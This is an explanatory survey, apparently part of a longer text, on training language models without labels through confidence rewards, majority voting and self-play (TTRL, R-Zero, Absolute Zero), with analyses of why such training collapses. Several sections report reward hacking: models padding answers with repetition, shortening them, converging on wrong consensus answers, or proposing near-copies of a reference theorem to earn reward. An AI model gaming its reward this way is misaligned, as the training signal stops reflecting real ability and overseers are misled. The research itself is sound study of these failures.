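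This error disappears if the result of each action does not depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments. The researchers tested this case with Mastermind, a game where the player guesses a secret code of coloured pegs. With reliable feedback, a policy trained on −log p did almost as well as possible. When they made one colour in each game produce random feedback, the same policy did worse than random guessing, while the policy trained on their alternative still did well. Montezuma's Revenge is not such a case, because the effect of pressing a button depends on where the player is standing.

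## Label-free training of language models: rewarding the model's own confidence

CDE added a curiosity bonus to a verifier's reward. Label-free training instead rewards the model for being confident in its answers to problems written by people, with no verifier or answer key. If a model's confident answers are right more often than its other answers, training for confidence should also raise accuracy. It often does at first, but with longer training accuracy usually falls while the reward keeps rising.

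### Two ways to score confidence

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these rewards into two families. Certainty rewards use the probabilities the model gives to tokens as it writes, and agreement rewards compare several answers to the same problem.

One certainty reward, *self-certainty*, is the average distance between the model's predictions and a blind guess:

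r = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, πₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 would give a reward of about 0.05, while 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would give 0.43. Other certainty rewards use the entropy of each distribution, the average log probability of the chosen tokens, or the probability of the whole answer.

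*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that Intuitor, which uses the model's self-certainty as its reward, matched GRPO using true labels on mathematics and sometimes did better on other tasks, such as writing code.

The main agreement reward is a majority vote:

r = 1 if the answer matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this reward in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning) to train models on the test problems themselves, without the solutions. For each problem, the model writes 64 answers, the most common one becomes the label, and 32 of the answers are used to update the model. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four benchmarks from 31.1% to 54.9%.

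### Learning from wrong labels

At the start of TTRL's training on the AIME, the majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose eight attempts give 5, 5, 5, 7, 7, 2, 9 and 4, and the right answer is 7. The vote picks 5, so the three 5s wrongly get 1 and the two 7s wrongly get 0, but the 2, 9 and 4 correctly get 0. A model whose mistakes are more scattered gets more of these correct zeros, and the untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts.

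However, the 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. In the example, the update makes 5 more likely and 7 less likely, no matter how many other wrong answers correctly receive no reward. The gains must therefore come from problems where the vote is right, or from training on one problem improving answers to others.

TTRL seems to do more than teach a model to give its usual answer every time. If that were all it did, the trained model could do no better than the original model's majority vote. On competition problems, He et al. found that the majority vote of the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 1,024 attempts was right 50.8% of the time, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time.

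Part of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in the MATH-500 benchmark but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score. Its answers averaged over 2,000 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged well under 700 tokens on both groups of problems, and accuracy rose to 71.2% and 76.3%, respectively. The model may have learned to finish its answers and present them properly. On the hardest problems, where this would help less, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

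### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues, whose team included Zuo and several other members of the TTRL team, then worked out where such training leads. They start from a common objective in reinforcement learning for language models, which penalises the policy π for moving away from a reference policy:

maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r] is the expected reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let p be the reference policy's probability of giving the majority answer. The reward treats all solutions that reach this answer alike, so the best policy keeps their relative probabilities and changes only their total, from p to some q. The objective becomes

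q − β[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q is zero, which gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose β = 1 and the majority answer starts with a share of 0.40, while another answer has 0.35:

| Round | Odds of the majority answer | Share of the majority answer | Share of the other answer |
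|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 13.39 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The calculation is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If the other answer is right, three rounds reduce its share from 35% to 4%.

He and colleagues proved that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes during training and every update increases its share by at least some fixed fraction of the full step to the optimum. Real training moves only part of the way to the optimum because it takes a single gradient step per round. They checked the result on four problems with 1,024 attempts per update. On one problem, the majority answer's share was 13% at the first step, 39% at the tenth, 91% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. On the other three, it also ended above 98%.

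The first assumption is the weaker one. Most of the experiments took a vote over only eight attempts, and in a vote that small, an answer the model gives 35% of the time will often beat one it gives 40% of the time. More importantly, the theorem treats each problem separately, but a model trains on many problems with the same parameters, so learning on one can change the majority answer on another. This is presumably how TTRL outperformed the original model's majority vote.

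The theorem's penalty is also relative to the latest policy in each round, so the odds keep multiplying. If the reference were always the original model, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.64. Even then, a weak penalty would make little difference in practice. He et al. tried β = 0.005, which lets the odds grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Their default runs had no penalty.

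The proof for certainty rewards is only a sketch, and it covers rewards that rise with the model's probability for its own answer. Self-certainty needs a separate argument because it depends on how peaked the model's next-token distribution is, not on which token the model picks. An answer can therefore contain an improbable token and still score well.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the majority vote as the reward and once with true labels. They tested both models on the AIME and AMC competitions. Early in training, the majority-vote model matched or beat the model trained on true labels. Later, its reward kept rising, but its test scores fell and fewer of its rewards agreed with the true labels. He and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, because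 the model has learned to earn the majority-vote reward without solving the problem.

The researchers then varied the temperature, the number of attempts, the penalty and the batch size for each update. The model collapsed sooner with more attempts per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole pass through the data with 8 or fewer. A vote over more attempts identifies the majority answer more reliably, but it also sharpens the policy faster. Reusing old attempts for many small updates led to collapse within 20 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

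The five rewards they tested did not all fail in the same way:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass.
- **Very short answers.** Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favours brevity, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 50-token answer scores 0.005.
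- **Repetition.** The two entropy-based rewards are averages over tokens, so a model can raise them by adding predictable text. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has an average log probability of −0.22. Padding it with 900 repeated tokens at 0.99 improves the average to −0.03.

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of such rewards, not an engineering problem. Their evidence is strong for this model but weaker for models in general. In a comparable run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, over 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. That share fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. Self-certainty also stayed stable with every number of attempts they tried, although the model barely improved.

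Several later methods try to make better use of the model's own answers. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, found that on complex problems the right answer is often in the minority, so majority voting gives it too little weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Majority Voting*, reported relative gains of 13.1% on the 2025 AIME and 8.1% on the AMC from a more fine-grained reward. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces Intuitor's average with comparisons between answers at different levels of certainty. It still takes every reward from the model's own probabilities, so it may only delay the problem.

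### Amplifying what the model already prefers

He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 epochs, rewarding it for high average log probability. They checked whether the model's most likely answer was right before and after training. It changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

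Training on a problem that the model gets wrong can still help it solve others. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each of them alone. Each time, the model began to solve the same two other problems, which it had previously got wrong. Those two had also changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model was probably already close to solving them.

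In a larger test with a similar result, He and colleagues selected 32 training problems for which the model's majority answer was wrong and made up over 40% of its responses. After 100 training steps, none of the majority-answer labels were right, but the model's scores on the AIME and AMC still rose. Since the labels were wrong, the gain probably came from something more general than learning the right mathematics, such as learning to reach a clear final answer. Ding (2026) notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that even random rewards can improve some base models.

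### Why small sets of problems are safer

The 32 wrong labels did little harm partly because there were only 32. He et al. trained the model for 600 steps on sets ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, using 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Repetition evidently did not cause the collapse, since the model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times and each problem in the largest set about once.

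This suits test-time training, where a model adapts to the problems it has to solve. When He and colleagues trained the model on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, its accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on the AIME. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. With 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model reached 0.057, about half the divergence with 512 problems.

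Ding offers a more exact explanation. Suppose that every problem has two possible answers, A and B, and that the log-odds of answering A on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects all the problems, like a general preference for one answer. λ sets how strongly v affects each of them. If p is the probability of A, a vote of three attempts pushes the log-odds towards the majority answer with an average force of

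F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The force is zero at p = 0.5, where neither answer has a majority. It is strongest when one answer has a probability of about 0.79, and it weakens as that probability approaches 1.

Suppose the model leans towards A on half the problems and towards B on the other half, so the forces on v cancel out. A chance push towards A then shifts the model slightly towards A on every problem. As long as no answer has a probability above 0.79, this shift strengthens the force from the problems where the model leans towards A and weakens the force from the others, so v moves further towards A. Once the more likely answer to each problem has a probability above 0.79, a push has the opposite effect on the forces and dies away.

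The outcome depends on which happens first. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, so a larger set takes longer to become decided, while v learns from all the problems at once. Ding's simulations put the critical number of problems at about

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln(F*/F₀))

where F₀ is the force at the start and F* is the maximum force. If the model starts with 62% confidence in its preferred answers, the logarithm is about 0.51. The critical number is then about 500 for λ = 0.1 and about 130 for λ = 0.2. These values of λ are only illustrations, but they show how sharply the limit falls when problems share more. Above it, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem, and the majority-vote reward reaches its maximum.

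Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the network collapsed more often than the theory predicted. When a bonus was added for keeping both answers in use across the problems, the network still collapsed, but along another shared direction.

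### Collapse as a measurement

He and colleagues use the timing of this collapse to estimate how much a model would gain from ordinary training with true labels. They define a model's *collapse step* as the point in majority-vote training where fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct, which means that nearly all its attempts agree and nearly all are wrong. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from ordinary training. Measuring the collapse step needs no labels and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the ordinary training.

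With the fastest settings, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, so the correlation could mostly reflect the gap between the three weakest models and the rest. The measure also seems less reliable for comparing models of different sizes, since Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

In a last experiment, the model checked its answers instead of counting them. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After writing an expression, the model was prompted to verify the arithmetic, and its verdict became the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 but then recovered, and the model finished with much better performance than one trained on a certainty reward. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one, so a model can usefully judge answers that it struggles to produce. But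 Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of the two verification prompts tested, whereas a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

### R-Zero: the model writes the problems too

In all these experiments, people supplied the problems and the model supplied only the reward. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model to generate the problems. It applies asymmetric self-play to mathematics questions by alternately training two copies of a base model, one to propose questions and the other to solve them.

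For each question, the solver writes ten answers. If p̂ is the share that match the most common answer, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

A question receives a reward of 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if three or seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree. A repetition penalty then reduces the reward in proportion to the share of similar questions in the batch. If a quarter of the questions closely resemble one another, each of them loses 0.25.

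After training the proposer, R-Zero generates 8,000 questions and keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. This filter removes questions that are too easy and some that are too confusing to have a clear answer. The solver then trains on the rest, using its own majority answers as labels. Removing the filter lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average on general reasoning tests from 31.2% to 26.7%, and removing the penalty lowered its mathematics average from 49.1% to 45.8%.

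Each round gave the solver 15 training steps. Its average scores on mathematics were:

| Model | Before training (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Round 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Training the proposer helped, since questions from an untrained one raised the 4B model's score by only 2.4 points. But the model gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first round, and its score was falling by the fourth. The larger models went more rounds before getting worse, the reverse of what He and colleagues found with a fixed set of problems. One possible reason is that R-Zero replaces its questions every round and discards those on which the solver's answers already agree.

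To find the cause of the decline, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The questions got harder, with the first-round solver's accuracy falling from 59% on the first round's questions to 47% on the third's. The share of majority labels that were correct also fell, from 79% to 69% and then 63%, so by the third round more than a third of the solver's training labels were wrong. Some of these apparent errors may be GPT-4o's own, since it is also more likely to fail on hard or badly worded questions.

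Wrong labels may not explain the whole decline, because TTRL raised AIME scores when only 37% of its labels were right. However, people wrote the math problems TTRL used, and those problems had definite answers. R-Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's answers are evenly split, and a question with two reasonable interpretations can cause that split as well as a hard question can. The proposer and the solver cannot change their reward formulas, but the solver's answers determine both rewards, and nothing outside the model corrects those answers.

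A little human data seems to help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a similar system, R-Few, that gives the proposer up to five human-made examples and trains the solver on questions of moderate uncertainty. After training models with R-Zero, Huang and colleagues trained them further on problems with true labels. The 4B model then scored 2.4 points higher than one trained on those labels alone, and the 8B model 3.7 points higher, so R-Zero can also prepare a model for training with a reliable reward.

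## Absolute Zero: a language model that sets its own coding problems

R-Zero wrote its own problems but had to treat its own majority answers as correct. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a language model write programs. Running a program shows its output, so the model can check its answers even to problems it can't reliably solve. The system, called the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses asymmetric self-play, with one pretrained model as both proposer and solver.

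### Three tasks from one program

Each task comes from a triplet (p, i, o), where p is a program, i is an input and o = p(i) is the output. The solver receives part of the triplet and must infer the rest.

| Task | The solver sees | The solver supplies | Python's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | Input | Runs the program on that input |
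| Induction | Some input–output pairs and a description | Program | Runs it on pairs the solver has not seen |

Suppose a program sorts a list and returns the second number, so [3, 1, 2] gives 2. In deduction, the solver gets the program and the list and has to answer 2. In abduction, it gets the program and the number 2, and may answer [2, 1, 5], since any input that produces 2 is correct. In induction, it gets examples, such as [3, 1, 2] giving 2 and [9, 4, 7] giving 7, and has to write the program.

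To propose a deduction or abduction task, the model sees six earlier triplets and writes a different program and an input for it. Python accepts the task if the program runs without an error, uses no forbidden modules (such as those for random numbers and the clock), and gives the same output when run twice. For induction, the model takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description. Python computes the outputs, but nothing checks whether the description is accurate.

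The system stores every valid task, whatever reward it earns, and later uses the stored tasks as examples for the proposer or to fill gaps in the solver's training batches. The store began with a single triplet, whose program returned its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say that the model could have started without it.

### How much a hard task pays

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. To score the proposer, the model attempts each new task 8 times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

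r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

| Successes out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The hardest task that the solver still manages once therefore pays most, and one more failure cuts the reward from 0.875 to nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, which seems to contradict the table. But the proposer cannot choose the number of successes, only a task with some underlying success rate p. All 8 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the expected reward is

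E[r] = 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

The proposer's expected reward is 0.53 for a task the solver gets right an eighth of the time, because a third of such tasks will show no successes. It peaks at 0.65 when the solver's success rate p is about 0.26, and falls to 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.07 at p = 0.01. The proposer does best with tasks that the solver fails about three times in four, which are harder than the evenly split tasks that R-Zero rewards.

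The update rule also differs from GRPO's. The system keeps six baselines, one for each combination of role and task type, much as SPIRAL kept one for each role in each game. Each baseline is an average over many tasks, so a correct answer can have a positive advantage even on a task the model would always solve.

### What the model gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people, none of which appeared in the self-play training.

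| Base model | Coding before (%) | Coding after (%) | Maths before (%) | Maths after (%) | Overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

Larger Qwen models gained more in mathematics but not in coding, where the gains were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points. Before training, the 14B model scored lower in mathematics than the 7B model, which suggests that its starting score understated its ability. Some of its 22.8-point gain in mathematics may therefore have come from learning to reason at length and give a clear final answer.

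The transfer from code to mathematics is still striking. Absolute Zero, starting from a coder model, gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Two models that other teams trained from the same coder model, using coding problems supplied by people, gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. The average gain across all the models trained on such problems was only 0.65 points, but most of them started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0%, so they had less room to improve.

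Absolute Zero's 7B coder model averaged 50.4% across coding and mathematics. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems supplied by people, averaged 48.6%. Three models trained on mathematics problems scored higher than Absolute Zero's model in mathematics.

Most of these gains did not depend on rewarding the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average for the ordinary 7B model fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. Removing the earlier triplets from the proposer's prompt lowered it to 43.8%, as did removing induction tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the solver-only comparison on the 7B coder model. Rewarding the proposer raised the coding average from 55.0% to 56.9%, but the mathematics average was 47.7% with the reward and 48.0% without it.

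One reason may be that two tasks can be equally difficult without being equally useful. *CompassPlay* rewards the proposer for

r = cos(g_task, g_ref)

where g_task is the gradient of the solver's error on the new task, which determines how training on it would change the parameters, and g_ref is the same gradient for 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. The reward is high when learning the task would push the model in the direction that also improves the reference problems. This raised the averages to 58.4% in coding and 50.4% in mathematics, at the price of bringing some human data back. It also opened a shortcut in a version for theorem proving, where the proposer could see the reference theorem. At one point, 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies of that theorem.

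Models that have already been trained extensively gain much less from Absolute Zero. Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, applied it to two instruction-tuned Llama models, which raised each model's mathematics average by about 1 point. For two models already trained to reason at length, the average fell by 0.3 and 2.0 points. SPIRAL's gains were also concentrated in base models, so self-play in both systems may mainly have replaced the first stage of ordinary reasoning training.

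### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means nobody supplied problems or answers for the self-play stage. The model had already learned Python, English and mathematics by predicting enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. People also chose the three task types, the prompts, the forbidden modules and both reward formulas.

The results depended heavily on this starting point. Qwen's coder model began 3.6 points behind the ordinary 7B model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, so its extra training on code seems to have made the self-play more productive. Llama gained only 3.2 points overall, compared with 4.5 when another team trained it on mathematics problems from people.

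*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) applies self-play to pretraining. A generator chooses programs for a 1-million-parameter model to learn from. Using the generator's reward generally worked better than picking programs at random, and reversing the reward's sign left the model worse than one with random parameters. The choice of self-generated material therefore matters even at the start of training, but the model is thousands of times smaller than Absolute Zero's, so these results give little indication of whether self-play could replace ordinary pretraining.

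In Absolute Zero, the model sets its own tasks, and Python and a fixed formula determine the reward. The model can't change the formula or how Python runs, but it does write the programs that produce the answers. If Python stopped rejecting bad programs, the reward would no longer be tied to the truth.

### Removing the data gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether a loop like Absolute Zero's depends more on its rewards or on its data gate. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their output, with one model again in both roles. They varied three things:

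- **The solver's reward.** A *grounded* solver earns 1 for matching Python's output. An *ungrounded* solver writes 16 answers and earns, for each, the share of the 16 that agree with it.
- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solver's success rate over 8 attempts. A grounded proposer uses Python's output to judge success, while an ungrounded one uses the output it claimed when it wrote the task.
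- **The gate.** When on, it admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. When off, it admits anything in a readable format.

They ran seven of the eight possible combinations and repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operations, such as addition and taking the larger of two numbers. Every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number, and the model had never seen the language in pretraining. Before self-play, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

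| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python (%) | Small language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71 | 61 |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | On | 67 | 63 |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | On | 67 | 60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

The Python scores were nearly the same with the gate on, whether or not the solver's reward used the right answers. Every Python run ended far below its starting score when the gate was off. The models also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code, so the decline extended beyond the exercise they practised.

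### Two routes to collapse

An ungrounded solver collapses because it is rewarded for agreement among its own answers. If 10 of its 16 answers match, each of those earns 10/16, or 0.625, while an answer that appears only once earns 0.0625. The update favours the common answer whether it is right or wrong, as in He and colleagues' sharpening theorem. Once all 16 agree, they all earn the same reward, and the solver learns nothing more from them. In the two ungated Python runs with an ungrounded solver, the reward approached 1 within about 200 steps while accuracy approached 0.

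A grounded solver must match Python's output rather than merely agree with itself, but that output is sometimes arbitrary. A program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time it runs, and the output of other programs depends on how the computer displays decimals or on something the program did earlier. Without the gate, the proposer filled the training pool with such programs. A solver could reason correctly about them and still be marked wrong, so the reward no longer distinguished good reasoning from bad.

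The small language has no ambiguous programs for a gate to reject, and the grounded solvers stayed near their starting score there without one. The ungrounded solvers still collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-agreement is a failure of the training process itself, while the grounded solvers failed because of Python's ambiguity.

The evidence for collapse is stronger here than the evidence for learning. The test in the small language had 150 problems, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about 4 points. The falls to 18% and 38% are far too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 53% to between 60% and 63% is only about two standard errors.

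In Python, a grounded proposer made the ungrounded solver collapse faster than an ungrounded proposer did, though it might seem the safer choice. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Their explanation is that a proposer rewarded according to Python's output writes clean, well-structured programs, and the solver's answers to these converge more easily. The solver's reward does not favour correct answers, so it reaches a false consensus sooner on cleaner problems.

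The speed difference is clear in their runs, but the explanation is less certain. They did not vary how clean the programs were while keeping everything else the same, and they argue elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on *ambiguous* tasks. Their proposer's reward, as defined, also lacks Absolute Zero's exception for tasks that the solver always fails. A grounded proposer would therefore earn the maximum reward once the solver's answers were unanimously wrong, and would have no incentive to propose different tasks. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer finished at 38%, compared with 18% for the run without one.

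### Small leaks and a shortage of tasks

Real filters are rarely all-or-nothing, so Pu and colleagues also let the gate admit a fraction ε of the programs that failed its check. With both roles ungrounded and ε at 0, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training tasks was 0.16. Raising ε to 5% widened the gap to 0.44, but accuracy on new Python problems only fell from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% when ε was 20%, but it dropped to 0.4% when ε was 40%.

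Test scores alone would have given little warning. The score on a broader test, which included other kinds of problems, was even slower to fall. At a 40% leak, when the model had lost nearly all its ability to predict outputs, the broader score was still 32.9%, slightly above its starting value. It didn't fall below that value until the leak reached 70%. The gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks gives an earlier warning, but measuring it requires the right answers, which a system that trains on agreement may not have.

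In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% when the gate stayed strict throughout. Oddly, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the start. This may be because individual runs vary a lot, in which case the exact thresholds are less reliable than the general pattern.

Even a perfect gate does not keep the model improving. With both rewards grounded, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems were coming in, learned more slowly until step 440 by practising on stored ones, and then stopped improving. Late in the ungrounded run with no leak, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified for the training pool. Relaxing the gate did not help, because new problems at the right difficulty were scarce. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. Other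 systems also run short of good proposals during long training, even with a strict proof checker.

### Does the gate decide, or the prior?

He et al. argued that whether an agreement reward helps or harms a model depends on its prior, meaning the answers it tends to give before this training. Pu et al. kept the prior fixed and got both outcomes by changing the gate. In their view, the prior shapes which false consensus a model would reach, and the gate determines whether the model reaches it.

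Their experiment shows that the prior alone does not determine the outcome, but it doesn't show that the gate alone does. The model of He and colleagues collapsed within 220 steps when it took a vote over 16 attempts, although its problems came from people and would have passed any reasonable validity check. Pu's gated runs also used 16 answers and lasted up to 700 steps, but they had a larger model, answers that were easier to check, and problems that changed during training. A strict gate has therefore so far been shown to be enough only in this loop.

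The two views are also more compatible than they seem. An ungrounded solver with a gate improved from 14% to 67% even though its reward never used a correct answer, so most of that ability must already have been in the model. The gate probably worked by leaving only problems on which the model's most common answer tended to be right, which is the condition He and colleagues say an agreement reward needs.

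Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, found that the prior can limit a loop even when the gate is strict and Python supplies the answers. Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether it does what its description asks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to misread "at most n" as "less than n", and the model then wrote descriptions and programs that shared the mistake. On all 431 suitable tasks that they checked in one round, Python's output agreed with the misreading. After three rounds of training on those outputs, the model gave the correct reading at most 3% of the time. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs instead, the figure rose to between 23% and 58%.

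This matters for Absolute Zero's induction tasks, where the proposer writes a description that Python cannot check. Deduction tasks are safer because the solver only has to predict what the program does. The same base model already got Python's rounding wrong before this training. It gave 55 for 54.5, but Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, which here is 54. Training on Python's real outputs greatly reduced this error.

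A correct answer key still has no effect if the model never produces a correct answer. Chauhan and colleagues taught a model to count from zero when asked for the "k-th smallest" number, and it then made this mistake on at least 99% of attempts. They kept only tasks that the solver got right between 1 and 7 times out of 8, which removed nearly every task that could have corrected the mistake, because the solver scored 0 out of 8 on them. In one run of six rounds the mistake barely became less common, while in another the model unlearned it after a slow start. Absolute Zero's proposer similarly gets no reward for a task that the solver always fails, so its training doesn't encourage it to look for the mistakes that the model makes most consistently.

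The corrections could also create new errors. After the model learned that "at most 7" includes 7, it more often counted the next number up when the list contained no 7. The proposer had written almost no tasks with such lists, so training rarely corrected this mistake.

### Tasks that no program can check

Python is one of several environments that can be used to check tasks and answers. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer acts in a simulated environment and then describes a task, and the solver is judged against the state the proposer reached. The gate rejects descriptions that mention an application or object the proposer never encountered. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) uses a program's record of events to check both questions and answers about video. But a mathematics problem written in ordinary words has no accompanying program to check it, and many useful tasks have no single right answer.

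OpenSIR, the system that Kwan and colleagues compared with Absolute Zero, treats the majority answer as correct, as R-Zero does. It starts from the question "What is 1+1?" and rewards the proposer for problems that are very different in meaning from all earlier problems and that need long solutions. It also rewards problems on which 50% to 90% of the solver's answers agree, with the highest reward at 70%. This range replaces a validity check, since a badly worded problem usually produces scattered answers.

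Kwan and colleagues then lowered the bottom of the range and asked GPT-5 to solve the resulting problems:

| Lowest agreement allowed | GPT-5 agrees with the majority answer (%) | Solver's maths average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.8 | 29.6 |
| 30% | 52.3 | 27.8 |
| 10% | 42.3 | 26.0 |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 25.6%, so the loosest setting removed nearly all the benefit. Many of the problems that looked hardest were broken. Absolute Zero can reward its proposer for tasks that are solved once in 8 attempts because running them in Python has already confirmed that they have an answer. A system without that check has to use easier problems.

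Rewarding variety helped too. Without this reward, the number of distinct concepts in OpenSIR's problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328, and the average mathematics score fell to 26.8%. OpenSIR also added 3.7 and 2.4 points to the scores of the two reasoning models that Absolute Zero had made slightly worse. But its performance levelled off with longer training, and it covered only mathematics.

*SPICE* (Self-Play In Corpus Environments; Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer passages from 20,000 web documents and has it write a question and take the answer from the text. The solver gets only the question, so the proposer has information that the solver lacks, even though one model plays both roles.

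Early in training, a passage about eclipses led to the question "What is the diameter of the Moon?" Later, the same passage led to a question about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star. The solver had to calculate the distance to the star from the star's size and the moon's size and distance. The answer was the Earth–Sun distance given in the passage.

The proposer's reward depends on the learnability score, s(1 − s), and is highest when half the attempts succeed:

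r = exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

In SPICE, a task attempted 8 times earns a reward of 1 if 4 attempts succeed, 0.82 if 2 do and 0.37 if 1 does. When Liu and colleagues replaced this reward with Absolute Zero's, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across all tests fell from 44.9% to 40.7%. With R-Zero's reward, which also favours an even split between successes and failures, the average was 43.6%. This is fair evidence against giving the hardest tasks the highest reward, at least when the reference answers are less reliable than those computed by Python.

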